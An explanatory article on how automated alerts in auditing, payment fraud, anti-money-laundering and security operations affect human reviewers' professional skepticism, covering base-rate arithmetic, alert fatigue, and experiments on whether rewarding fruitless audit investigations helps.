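# Data analytics and professional skepticism: how automated alerts change the behaviour of human reviewers

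## What are automated alerts and professional skepticism?

An automated alert is a case, transaction or account that software has marked for a person to check. Accounting firms, online shops and banks use such software because they handle far more records than their staff could read. The software compares every record with a set of rules or a statistical model of normal activity, and passes the unusual ones to a human reviewer, who decides whether anything is wrong. Fraud and serious error are rare, so most alerts have an innocent explanation, but the reviewer has to stay willing to examine the next one properly.

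Auditors call that willingness professional skepticism. It is their duty to keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically, and regulators have written it into auditing standards. Fraud analysts and money-laundering investigators work under other rules and seldom use the phrase, but they face much the same choice between looking further and closing a case.

### Three flagged items

An external audit is an independent check of a company's financial statements. Journal entries are the individual postings in the accounts behind those statements, and a manager can inflate profit by posting a false one. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt, therefore requires auditors to test journal entries in every audit. The current wording is in the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to financial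 periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

The IAASB's *Technology Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) includes a worked example about a garden centre whose auditor uses a tool with 50 routines. Each routine picks out entries with a suspicious feature, such as a weekend date or an amount ending in 999. Weekend dates are little cause for suspicion here because the centre trades at weekends. But it closes in December and January, so the auditor adds a routine to flag revenue recorded in those months.

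Suppose the routine catches a sale dated 14 January. A junior auditor or an audit senior will probably see it first. The senior has a few years' experience and runs the daily work at the client. The senior can accept an explanation (an online voucher sale, say), ask for the invoice and the bank receipt, or take the matter to the audit manager, who supervises several audits and reviews the seniors' files. The manager reports to the engagement partner, who is responsible for the whole audit. Once the evidence points to fraud, the senior has less discretion. Under the IAASB's revised standard, the auditor must question management at an appropriate level and, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the partner must decide whether the team has to do more work.

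The manager and partner judge the senior's work. If the company is listed in the United States, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, may judge it too. In *Audit Focus* (2025), PCAOB staff described common failings among auditors of smaller public companies. Some firms had set criteria for suspicious entries but then tested none of the entries that met them, or tested a few without a good reason for leaving out the others.

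A missed misstatement, meaning a wrong figure or disclosure in the financial statements, can mislead investors and bring lawsuits against the firm. Investigating a harmless entry has less serious consequences, but they come sooner. *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors’ data analytics journey*, a research review by Li, lists late reports, overrun time budgets and strained client relations. A time budget is the number of hours a firm allots to each part of an audit, and managers can easily see an overrun. An investigation that finds nothing can also count against whoever started it.

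Reviewers have much less time to question a card payment in an online shop. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with a large merchant whose software scores each payment for fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approved payments below 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejected those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts reviewed the payments in between, along with some that the merchant's own rules had selected.

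For example, an analyst reviewing a $100 payment with a score of 560 sees the billing and shipping addresses, the goods, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. She can approve the payment, reject it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may do more research or contact the customer. The business measures her on speed as well as correctness.

It costs the merchant more if she approves a fraudulent payment than if she rejects a genuine one. After analysing the data and consulting the analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues set the cost of approving a fraudulent payment at $300, which covers the lost goods, the card processor's charges and the risk that lax checks attract more fraud. They set the average cost of rejecting a genuine payment at $80, based on a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future business is worth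 $300. Escalation adds ten minutes, and the researchers assumed that the senior analyst always reaches the right answer. These are estimates for one merchant, but they show why counting right and wrong decisions can be misleading.

In a bank's money-laundering unit, an alert might flag a run of cash deposits into a café owner's account, each just under the amount the bank must report to the authorities. A first-level analyst compares the deposits with the account's history and what the bank knows about the business, then either closes the alert with a written reason or passes it to an investigator, who can seek more documents. If suspicion remains, a designated officer or a senior colleague decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the national financial intelligence unit.

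Quality checkers and internal auditors review the unit's decisions, and the bank's supervisor may reopen closed alerts long afterwards. Missed laundering lets criminal money through and exposes the bank to fines. Needless suspicion wastes investigators' time and can leave an innocent customer with a delayed payment or a closed account. The customer often gets no explanation, because the law generally forbids staff to reveal that they have filed a report.

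The three reviewers also differ in what they learn afterwards. The shop learns that a payment it approved was fraudulent when the real cardholder disputes the charge, but it may never find out that a payment it rejected was genuine. The auditor who pulls the invoice often settles the question during the audit. The bank's investigator may hear nothing more after sending a report.

### From samples to whole ledgers

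For most of the history of modern auditing, auditors checked large sets of records by sampling. An auditor might select 60 invoices from 20,000, check each against its supporting documents, and use the results to judge the other 19,940. Audit data analytics are software-based tests and visualisations that look for patterns and anomalies in a client's data. A test can instead cover all 20,000 invoices at once, and it often produces a long list of anomalies. Li points out that testing a full population is bound to turn up more apparent violations than testing a sample, and that auditors do not have the resources to investigate them all. They therefore have to decide which to pursue, and in what order.

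Sometimes the software also sets the order in which items are reviewed. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) studied detectors that score every posting in a ledger by how unusual it is, so that an auditor can start with the most unusual and work down until time runs out. The largest client ledger in the study held 279,975 postings, so a list of 100 would cover less than 0.04% of it.

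Gronewald and colleagues planted five kinds of anomaly in the ledger and checked which ones reached each detector's top 100. Three detectors did almost perfectly by the usual measure, each placing 98 planted anomalies there on average. But at least 95.8 of those were of a single kind, postings to an account the company had never used before. An auditor could have reviewed the whole list carefully and still learned almost nothing about the other four kinds, which shows that diligence cannot make up for what the ranking leaves out. Another detector found only about a third as many anomalies, but they were of several kinds. Because the researchers planted the anomalies themselves, the hit rates don't indicate how many alerts would be genuine in a real audit.

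A properly drawn random sample supports a conclusion about the records nobody examined, but the top of a ranked list does not, because the software selected those records for being unusual. According to the IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023), auditors may test only some of the flagged items if they have a reasonable basis for a conclusion about all the flagged items, which may mean sorting unlike items into groups first. They still need evidence about the items that the tool did not flag.

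In the same guidance, the IAASB advises against changing a tool's settings merely to reduce the work or to produce the same number of exceptions as last year. An auditor without enough time should revise the audit plan instead. In the United States, the PCAOB has clarified that auditors who use software to select transactions for investigation should determine whether those items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the client's controls. At the planning stage, however, when auditors are using a tool to identify risks, they may not need to investigate every unusual item.

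### Noticing a problem and acting on it

The PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024) defines professional skepticism as approaching the audit with "a questioning mind" and weighing the evidence critically. The international definition, which South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, reproduces in *Professional Skepticism in the 2014 IAASB Handbook*, also includes alertness to conditions that may indicate misstatement through error or fraud. The PCAOB lists that alertness among the things skepticism involves. It also requires auditors not to accept evidence that is less than persuasive, and not to assume that management is either honest or dishonest.

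The American standard describes a neutral stance, but researchers often measure something a little different. Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, observed that studies commonly treat an auditor as more skeptical if he rates the risk of misstatement higher or demands more evidence. The difference hardly matters when the accounts are wrong, but it can matter a good deal when an alert is harmless. An auditor who checks the January invoice, finds it persuasive and stops may have done exactly what the standard asks, yet he would score as less skeptical than a colleague who ordered three further tests. When an experiment finds "more skepticism", the auditors may have done better work or only more of it.

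The two measures correspond to a distinction used throughout this research between skeptical judgment, which is recognising that something may be wrong, and skeptical action, which is doing something about it, such as running another test or telling a manager. Researchers separate the two because in several experiments people noticed a problem but did not act on it. *How do Auditors Move from Skeptical Judgment to Skeptical Action?* (2019) reports from interviews with eight experienced auditors that doubt about a client does not always lead to action. Eight interviews can show that this happens, but not how common it is.

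Skeptical judgment and skeptical action may have different causes. According to *Linking skeptical judgment with skeptical action*, auditors who identified more closely with a client showed less skeptical judgment, while the link between judgment and action was stronger among auditors more committed to the profession. If that is right, training people to spot anomalies will help only those who miss them.

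In the largest of these studies, *Using Field-Based Evidence to Understand the Antecedents to Auditors' Skeptical Actions* (Hardies, Janssen and colleagues, 2025), more than 600 auditors at six firms reported how they had behaved on one of their own audits. The strongest influences on skeptical action included their firm's professional orientation, their own sense of accountability, their motivation and a skeptical temperament. Their intentions to act skeptically depended most on social norms, roughly what they thought others expected of them, and less on their own attitudes or their confidence that they could do it. The results need some caution because people do not always describe their own conduct accurately, but they fit the position of an audit senior who may be quite sure that an entry looks odd but also knows that the manager wants the section finished by Friday.

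The standards close part of the gap by making some actions compulsory. The IAASB requires the auditor to investigate if people at the client give inconsistent answers or a document appears not to be authentic, but someone still has to recognise the inconsistency first. Weak performance also persists. According to *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the SEC, the American securities regulator, PCAOB inspections consistently raise concerns about due professional care, the broader duty that includes skepticism.

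### Trusting the software too much or too little

Data analytics adds hazards that Li groups under five headings: the auditor's attitude to the tool, the data that go into it, the anomalies that come out, the auditor's mindset, and the people and institutions around the audit. Having too much data can do harm. In a 1992 experiment that Li cites, irrelevant evidence made auditors' assessments of fraud risk less extreme. An auditor who cannot follow a client's advanced computer systems may also rely on management to explain them. The review draws on work up to 2021, and a fair amount of it extends findings from ordinary audit tasks to analytics. Li acknowledges this in the discussion of mindsets, since few studies had examined auditors using these tools. The review is better read as a list of plausible hazards than as a measure of how large each one is.

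Attitudes toward automated alerts include two opposite errors. One is automation bias, which means following a machine's output without enough independent checking. Researchers first identified it in aircraft cockpits. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* traces a still widely used definition to Mosier and Skitka, who in 1996 described people using automated cues as a substitute for vigilant searching. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it more broadly as over-reliance on an automated system, which can persist when other information contradicts the output.

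In an auditing example from the IAASB, a client's costing system shows a lumber price far above last year's. The auditor remembers hearing that lumber prices have been falling, but he accepts the figure because the client built the system for precisely this purpose. With alerts, the same bias can cause two kinds of error. A reviewer may reject a payment only because its score is high, or may overlook a bad entry because no routine flagged it. Li is concerned about the second error, and suggests that a very large dataset can create the illusion that nothing is missing.

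Algorithm aversion is the reverse. It means discounting advice because it comes from a machine, even when the machine is at least as good as a person. Li reports an experiment by Commerford and colleagues in which auditors received evidence contradicting management's estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from an artificial intelligence system than when it came from a human specialist. Their distrust of the software made them less skeptical of management's estimate.

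Neither error can be identified from a reviewer's decisions alone. Someone who dismisses 19 out of 20 alerts may be averse to the software, tired, or right, if those 19 were harmless. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how often the software is wrong. Identifying algorithm aversion also requires knowing how the reviewer would have responded to the same warning from a colleague.

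## Why are most alerts false, and when is one worth investigating?

When fraud and error are rare, even good software produces mostly false alerts. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 entries in a ledger are misstated. This share, 0.1%, is the base rate. An auditor's tool catches 90% of the misstated entries (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones (its false positive rate), so it flags 90 misstated entries and 1,998 sound ones. The tool's precision, the share of its alerts that are genuine, is 90 out of 2,088, or about 4%.

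The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The false positive rate affects precision far more than the detection rate does, because the 2% false positive rate applies to 99,900 entries and the 90% detection rate applies to only 100. If the tool caught all 100 misstatements, its precision would rise only to 4.8%. Halving the false positive rate instead would nearly double precision, to 8.3%.

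If the auditor chooses a stricter setting that catches 70% of the misstated entries and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest, the list shrinks to 70 genuine alerts and about 200 false ones, and precision rises to 26%. But the tool now misses 30 misstatements instead of 10.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same reasoning to software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine.

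Axelsson expected the officer to learn to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to check. This expectation was conjecture based on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. Researchers have since tested the idea by varying the share of alerts that prove harmless.

That share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. The looser setting has a false positive rate of 2%, but 96% of its alerts are false. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that researchers had used "false alarm rate" for either quantity, and some had used it for the share of attacks that a tool misses. At least one review had compared figures calculated in different ways as if they were the same measure.

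Test data can also make a tool look much better than it will be in use. Erbacher mentions a dataset in which 40% of the cases were attacks. On data like that, the looser setting would have a precision of 97%, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate as before. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a tool that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% of the ledger's entries correctly.

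### The investigation threshold

An alert is worth investigating when the chance that it is genuine exceeds the cost of checking it divided by the benefit of catching a true case. If a check costs $200 and catching a misstatement is worth $10,000, the threshold is 2%. Alerts from the looser setting are genuine 4.3% of the time, so the firm should investigate them even though about 96% are false. Each $200 check yields an average benefit of $431.

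The model is only an illustration, and its amounts are invented. Its assumptions are that a check always reveals the truth, that the firm has enough staff, and that nothing on the screen distinguishes one alert from another. With the same amounts, the two settings compare as follows.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine alerts | 90 | 70 |
| False alerts | 1,998 | 200 |
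| Precision | 4.3% | 25.9% |
| Misstatements missed | 10 | 30 |
| Cost of checking every alert | $417,600 | $54,000 |
| Value of misstatements caught | $900,000 | $700,000 |
| Net gain | $482,400 | $646,000 |

The stricter setting comes out ahead, even though the looser setting's alerts are worth checking on average. If the looser setting also raises every alert that the stricter one does, it adds 1,818 alerts, of which only 20 are genuine. That is 1.1%, which is below the threshold for checking. The extra checks would pay only if catching a misstatement were worth more than $18,180. For a material misstatement in a listed company's accounts it may well be, so the choice of setting depends on the cost of a miss as well as the share of false alerts.

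The threshold also depends on the action. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimate that approving a fraudulent payment costs the online merchant $300 and rejecting a genuine one costs $80, so rejecting a payment costs less than approving it once the chance of fraud exceeds about 21%. A reviewer could sensibly take a closer look at a much lower chance, because looking costs less than turning a customer away.

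In a bank, escalating a case can take far longer than opening it. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* describes a survey in which banks spent an average of 21.41 hours on each report they filed with the authorities. FinCEN, the American regulator, estimated 1.98 hours. The survey came from the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for banks, which has an interest in showing that the rules are burdensome. But even 1.98 hours is a long time to spend on a weak suspicion.

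### When the reviewer's threshold differs from the firm's

When an auditor catches a misstatement, the firm gets most of the benefit, but the auditor may bear most of the cost of investigating. Suppose an audit senior bears the full $200 cost, through unpaid evenings and an overrun time budget, and the credit for finding a misstatement is worth only $500 to her. Her threshold is then 200 ÷ 500, or 40%. Even if she understood the probabilities perfectly, she would dismiss every alert from either setting, including those that are 26% likely to be genuine.

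If the firm pays her a reward for investigating, whatever she finds, her threshold becomes the cost minus the reward, divided by her benefit. A reward worth $100 lowers it to 20%, so she would investigate alerts from the stricter setting but not the looser one. A reward of $190 lowers it to 2%, which matches the firm's threshold. Above $200, she gains by investigating every alert, including those with no chance of being genuine. A penalty for finding nothing would raise her threshold again.

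Workplace incentives can make analysts more or less willing to act on an alert. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 staff at seven security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks. They note earlier research showing that some centres judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which discourages analysts from spending time on doubtful alerts. But at centres that serve outside customers, interviewees described pressure to report anything suspicious, because a missed attack could make them look incompetent or lead to fines. One engineer said most analysts were afraid not to raise alarms with the customer. In the model, avoiding blame is part of the analyst's benefit, and if that part is large enough, her threshold can fall below the one that would suit the customer.

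### How many alerts are false in practice?

The most frequently repeated estimate of the share of money laundering alerts that are false is 95% to 98%. It appears in brackets, with no supporting data or reference, in Lannoo and Parlour (2021), *Anti Money Laundering in the EU*, a task force report from a Brussels think tank. The same report elsewhere criticises the shortage of good data on money laundering. Later papers, including *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021), cite the figure as though it were a finding.

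Other papers give similar figures. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) cites a source for the claim that over 98% of alarms can be false. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), a case study of one bank, gives a figure of over 90%, but takes it from an earlier publication, not from the bank's records. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence because none of the papers reports its own count of alerts.

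The American banks surveyed for the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about four for every 100 alerts. That fits the 95% to 98% range, but the ratio only roughly measures precision, because one report can cover several alerts and some reports begin with a tip from staff. More importantly, a report records only a suspicion. Among the banks that kept records, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. A report that drew no inquiry may still have described real laundering, so the true share of false alerts could be higher or lower than the ratio suggests.

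Figures for computer security vary much more. The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one lead analyst's estimate. In their separate survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. One said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, mostly in Britain, and do not claim that the results generalise. Erbacher cites a survey of executives by the security vendor FireEye in which 52% of alerts were false.

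For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) obtained more than 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre and sorted the 14.4 million recorded between December 2020 and July 2022. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01% of the sorted alerts, and failed attacks for 27%. Another 49% had legitimate explanations, and the researchers could not explain the remaining 24%.

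The 0.01% represents 1,114 alerts from just three attacks, and a single compromised database server produced 1,101 of them, so the number of genuine alerts is a poor measure of the number of attacks. The centre's software had also automatically blocked the source of 45% of the alerts, but that still left nearly 14,000 a day for a security team of nine. The genuine share also depends on what counts as a true alert, and rises from 0.01% to 27% if failed attacks are included.

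At the other end of the range, Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, reported that customers' analysts had graded 19% of incidents as true, 35% as false and 46% as benign. An incident is a group of related alerts, a larger unit than Yang and colleagues used. The data also leave out incidents that nobody graded, and Microsoft capped the number of near-identical examples, which probably removed many repetitive harmless ones. Because the incidents were selected in these ways, the 19% is not an estimate of the chance that the next alert is genuine.

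Journal entry testing has the thinnest evidence. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) ran standard rule-based tests on 5,000 artificial postings, 50 of them anomalous. The rules caught all 50 but wrongly flagged 942 others, so only about 5% of the alerts were genuine. The paper's table reports a precision of 0.53, which is consistent with an average of the scores for anomalous and normal postings. Such an average does not measure the share of alerts that are genuine.

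Even the 5% precision depends on the 1% base rate the researchers chose. With one anomaly per 1,000 postings, the same rules would have a precision of about 0.5%. Kadir and colleagues also used a real ledger, but they had no independent record of which entries were bad, so they used the rule-based tests to label the entries. Results from that ledger therefore measure how well other tools agree with the rules, not how often the rules are wrong.

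### False alarms and benign triggers

Several of these figures combine two kinds of harmless alert. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees used "false alarm" only for an alert with no real security event behind it, and "benign trigger" for a correct match that the organisation chooses to ignore. For example, a rule might flag computers running an outdated version of Java that the company still needs for a system it can't yet replace. The interviewees attributed most of their supposed false positives to benign triggers, and one said a rule's condition could be "perfectly matched" in completely legitimate circumstances.

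The audit equivalent is the routine that flags the garden centre's weekend entries. It works as the auditor specified, so making it better at detecting weekends would not remove any alerts. Adjusting it for the centre's opening hours would remove nearly all of them.

The boundary is not always clear. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees had a customer who sold a "drop table", which the interviewee took to be a folding side table. The same two words form a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm. The words matched the rule, but there was no security event, which makes this a false alarm caused by a crude rule. The team couldn't turn the rule off, because a real attack would contain the same words. Freitas and Gharib found that security centres disagreed about the category, and they blamed the lack of a standard definition for most of their software's grading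 errors.

Yang and colleagues used the term "benign trigger" broadly. Over a third of their benign triggers were notices that a logging system had failed, which had nothing to do with attacks. Many others came from security tests that the centre had arranged itself. Identifying these tests took a lot of manual work, partly because staff had not recorded what they were running. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up without documenting it.

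Once someone has confirmed the cause of a benign trigger, a reviewer can reasonably close later alerts with the same cause quickly. But the explanation can go out of date. An attacker could still exploit the old Java version, and the garden centre's weekend entries could include a fraudulent one.

### Reasoned dismissal and alert fatigue

A reviewer makes a reasoned dismissal when she weighs the evidence and closes an alert because the chance that it is genuine falls below a sensible threshold. If most alerts are harmless, she will close most of them this way. The judgment often depends on facts the software lacks. One analyst in Alahmadi and colleagues' study had learned to check where a customer was based, because a lack of traffic on a Friday might only reflect a different working week. Another team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to an outside company before discovering that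 the customer had just bought the company.

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention or response among people who handle many alerts, most of them false. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, list habits that develop under this pressure, such as suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming by severity and relying too much on the tool's severity scores. A tired reviewer does not read the details of each alert, so she decides differently from a careful reviewer on the rare alert where those details should change the decision.

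Ndichu and colleagues propose a formal test for fatigue with three measures: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. By their definition, fatigue emerges when any of these exceeds a limit the site sets. That seems too broad, because a team may leave low-value alerts unexamined as a matter of policy, and an inexperienced analyst may mislabel harmless ones even when rested. Falling accuracy is closer to what people mean by fatigue, though measuring it requires alerts of similar difficulty throughout the shift and a reliable record of which were genuine.

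Without that information, even a disastrous dismissal is hard to classify. Before hackers stole card data from the American retailer Target in 2013, the company's new detection software flagged their malware. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it, and suggest that staff there may have been skeptical of it. We know from the theft that the decision was wrong, but not whether someone had examined the alarm and judged the risk to be low, or had already stopped reading alarms properly.

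## What happens to auditors who investigate and find nothing, and do rewards help?

An auditor whose manager marks her down for a fruitless investigation will want stronger grounds before she starts another. Researchers call it costly skepticism when an investigation was justified but used up time or goodwill and found no misstatement. Several experiments have tested whether supervisors mark auditors down for such investigations, and whether rewarding them makes auditors more willing to investigate.

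Auditors who investigate often find nothing because few accounts are badly wrong. The working paper *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer cites a study of 160 audit samples in which nearly 60% contained no misstatement. The auditors in the paper's own experiment had almost three years' experience on average, and 26% of them had never detected a material misstatement.

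### How supervisors judge a fruitless investigation

Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, asked 96 audit seniors to evaluate a junior auditor in a written case. The junior had noticed a red flag and investigated it. The evidence and the junior's conduct were the same for everyone, but some seniors read that the investigation had found a misstatement and others that it had not. They rated the junior on a scale from −5 (below expectations) through 0 (met expectations) to +5 (above expectations). Where the junior had kept the senior informed, the average rating was 3.18 when the investigation found a misstatement and 1.69 when it did not.

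This is an outcome effect, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. Consulting the supervisor did not remove it. Schaefer and Brazel report in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* that the gap appeared even when the evaluators had themselves approved the investigation. It also persisted when the client's audit committee, the board members who oversee the audit, strongly backed the team, although such backing should protect the team from complaints about cost.

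Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 89 audit seniors from two large firms. In the case they read, revenue at a sporting goods division had risen by 7% while its workforce and production space had each shrunk by about 20%. A junior auditor investigated the mismatch, went well over budget, and learned that the division had moved some operations overseas. In one version of the case, the move fully explained the mismatch. In the other, the overseas operation was recording revenue too early.

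The seniors gave Sam an average of 3.26 when he found the misstatement and 1.65 when he didn't, almost exactly the earlier result. The gap is just under one standard deviation, which is large by the usual conventions. These seniors had evaluated eight juniors on average, compared with three in the first study, so practice at evaluating people does not seem to eliminate the gap.

When an auditor finds a misstatement, the audit file records a correction to the accounts, but a fruitless investigation may appear only as extra hours. As a remedy, the researchers showed half of the seniors a note in the budget file that described the mismatch, cited the auditing standards and explained why Sam had done more work. When he found nothing, his average rating was 1.67 with the note and 1.63 without it. The note made seniors slightly more inclined to see the hours as a normal cost of the audit instead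 of lost time, but it did not noticeably improve his rating. Some participants had misread the materials (13 who saw no note said they had seen a detailed explanation), but excluding everyone who failed such a check did not change the result.

Brazel and his co-authors describe the lower ratings as a penalty, although the average of 1.65 is still well above "met expectations". Firms rank auditors against their peers when they decide on raises and promotions, so an auditor with a good rating can still lose out to colleagues with better ones.

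A more serious gap is that neither experiment included a junior who noticed the mismatch and ignored it. Suppose that 5% of investigations like Sam's find a misstatement. His expected rating for investigating is then 0.05 × 3.26 + 0.95 × 1.65, or 1.73. Investigating is good for his career only if a junior who ignored the mismatch and finished on time would average less than that, and nobody measured that junior's rating. Brazel and colleagues list the decision not to investigate as a subject for future research.

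By the same arithmetic, a higher rating for finds would give Sam little extra reason to search. The common defence of the supervisors, that any employer may reward results, overlooks this. Finds are so rare that raising their rating to the maximum of 5 would add only 0.09 to Sam's expected rating. Raising the rating for a fruitless search by 0.1 would add slightly more. A firm that wants its staff to follow up weak but worthwhile signals therefore has to look mainly at how it treats fruitless searches.

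### What one reward did

Rewarding costly skepticism seems the natural remedy, and Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested it on 112 audit seniors at an international firm, 110 of whom gave complete answers. The seniors imagined being in their first year on the audit of a listed manufacturer, under a manager who had never evaluated them. This situation is common, and the working paper cites evidence that people who were not on the audit the year before charge about half of a team's hours.

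In the story, the seniors had already shown skepticism that year by doing extra work to check a change they had noticed in the client's assumptions about how long some of its assets would last. They found nothing, annoyed the client and ran over budget. The researchers then told half of the seniors, chosen at random, that their manager had rated this work "exceeded expectations". They told the other half that it had been rated "met expectations", which auditors do not regard as a reward.

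Next, the seniors tested the sales of one division. Sales had grown by 9%, and the other financial figures were consistent with that growth. But the non-financial measures, such as the number of customers, patents and employees, had all fallen, by 1% for some seniors (a minor red flag), 21% for others (moderate) and 41% for the rest (severe). The researchers warned all the seniors that more testing would probably exceed the budget and that the client would resent it if it proved unwarranted. Each senior then accepted the sales figure or asked for more work.

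| | Minor | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for more work, no reward | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| Asked for more work, reward | 45% | 53% | 44% |
| Planned to tell the manager, no reward | 31% | 36% | 79% |
| Planned to tell the manager, reward | 44% | 50% | 53% |
| Perceived inconsistency (1 to 10), no reward | 4.4 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| Perceived inconsistency (1 to 10), reward | 5.8 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

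Of the rewarded seniors, 47% asked for more work, compared with 53% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the unrewarded seniors were twice as likely to ask for more work on a severe red flag as on a minor one, while severity made almost no difference to the rewarded seniors.

The rewarded seniors had seen the problem. They rated the severe inconsistency at 7.2 out of 10, not far below the unrewarded seniors' 7.9. But their skeptical judgment didn't lead to skeptical action. Unrewarded seniors who saw a larger inconsistency were more likely to ask for work on it (a correlation of 0.37), while there was no such link among the rewarded seniors (−0.06). The figures for telling the manager are perhaps more worrying, because mentioning a red flag takes much less effort than investigating it, and a manager who isn't told about it can't decide to investigate.

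The researchers use prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, to explain why a reward might have this effect. The theory holds that people tend to avoid risk when they see themselves as ahead. An auditor who doesn't expect to be rewarded for costly skepticism treats a good rating for it as a windfall. She doubts that it will happen again, and another fruitless search could lose her the advantage she has just gained, so she decides, in the working paper's words, to "quit while you're ahead".

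Some of the seniors' other answers fit this account. The researchers asked the seniors where they would rank among those in their office if they consistently received the same evaluation. On a 10-point scale, the rewarded seniors ranked themselves at 8.7 and the unrewarded seniors ranked themselves at 4.9. The rewarded seniors also expected their manager to rate their work on sales lower than they rated it themselves, while the unrewarded seniors tended to expect a higher rating than their own.

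### How strong is the evidence that the reward backfired?

The working paper's claim that the reward reduced skepticism depends on a mediation analysis, because the raw results do not establish it. This statistical method divides an effect into the routes by which it might operate. The reward raised the seniors' view of their rank, and seniors who ranked themselves higher were less likely to ask for more work, after controlling for the reward itself. This route had a significant negative effect. The rest of the reward's effect was positive, though only marginally significant, and the two roughly cancelled out. The researchers estimate that without the negative route, 75% of the rewarded seniors would have asked for more work, instead of 47%.

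That estimate is fragile. The researchers assigned the reward at random, but they could not assign the seniors' beliefs about rank. Those who put themselves near the top may also have been more confident in their own reading of the accounts, for example. The two groups' average answers about rank were also more than two standard deviations apart, so the data contain few rewarded seniors who saw their rank as unrewarded ones did, and the 75% is largely a product of the statistical model.

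The comparison for severe red flags is easier to interpret, but it involves very few people. Fourteen of 20 unrewarded seniors asked for more work, against 8 of 18 rewarded ones. The unrewarded rate was 26 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 points lower to 56 points higher. It is also risky to conclude that the reward changed how seniors responded to severity because one group showed a significant trend and the other showed none. A direct comparison of the two trends, using the working paper's figures, gives a p-value of about 0.11, so chance could plausibly account for the difference.

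The researchers had not predicted this pattern either. They expected severe red flags to weaken the harmful effect of the reward, since a manager or inspector would be more likely to notice an ignored one. They suggested afterwards that the seniors saw severe flags as more expensive to investigate, and the seniors did rate a budget overrun as more likely in those cases. This explanation is reasonable, but testing it needs a new experiment.

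### When auditors can count on the reward

If a single reward works poorly because auditors don't trust it to recur, a dependable reward should work better. The working paper has some indirect evidence for this. The seniors said how likely their real managers were to reward an investigation that went over budget, strained relations with the client and found nothing. Among those who had not received the reward in the experiment, the third with the most supportive managers reported more motivation to be skeptical (8.5 out of 10, against 6.8 for the rest). Past rewards for skepticism in general, with no mention of the outcome, were unrelated to what the seniors did. But the researchers had not assigned the seniors to their managers, and auditors who are already motivated to be skeptical may remember their managers more kindly.

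The published article, *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism? It Depends* (2021), adds two experiments. North Carolina State University's summary, *Challenges of encouraging skepticism in financial statement auditors* (2021), describes all three. The second experiment repeated the first with 36 practising auditors and 52 graduate students in accounting. The auditors reacted to the reward as before, but the students became more likely to follow up on red flags after receiving it. Brazel concluded that auditors learn on the job to be surprised by such rewards.

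The third experiment involved 71 accounting students. The researchers told half of them that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism, and this produced a larger increase in both noticing and investigating red flags. According to the article's abstract, consistent rewards made participants less averse to risk and more skeptical.

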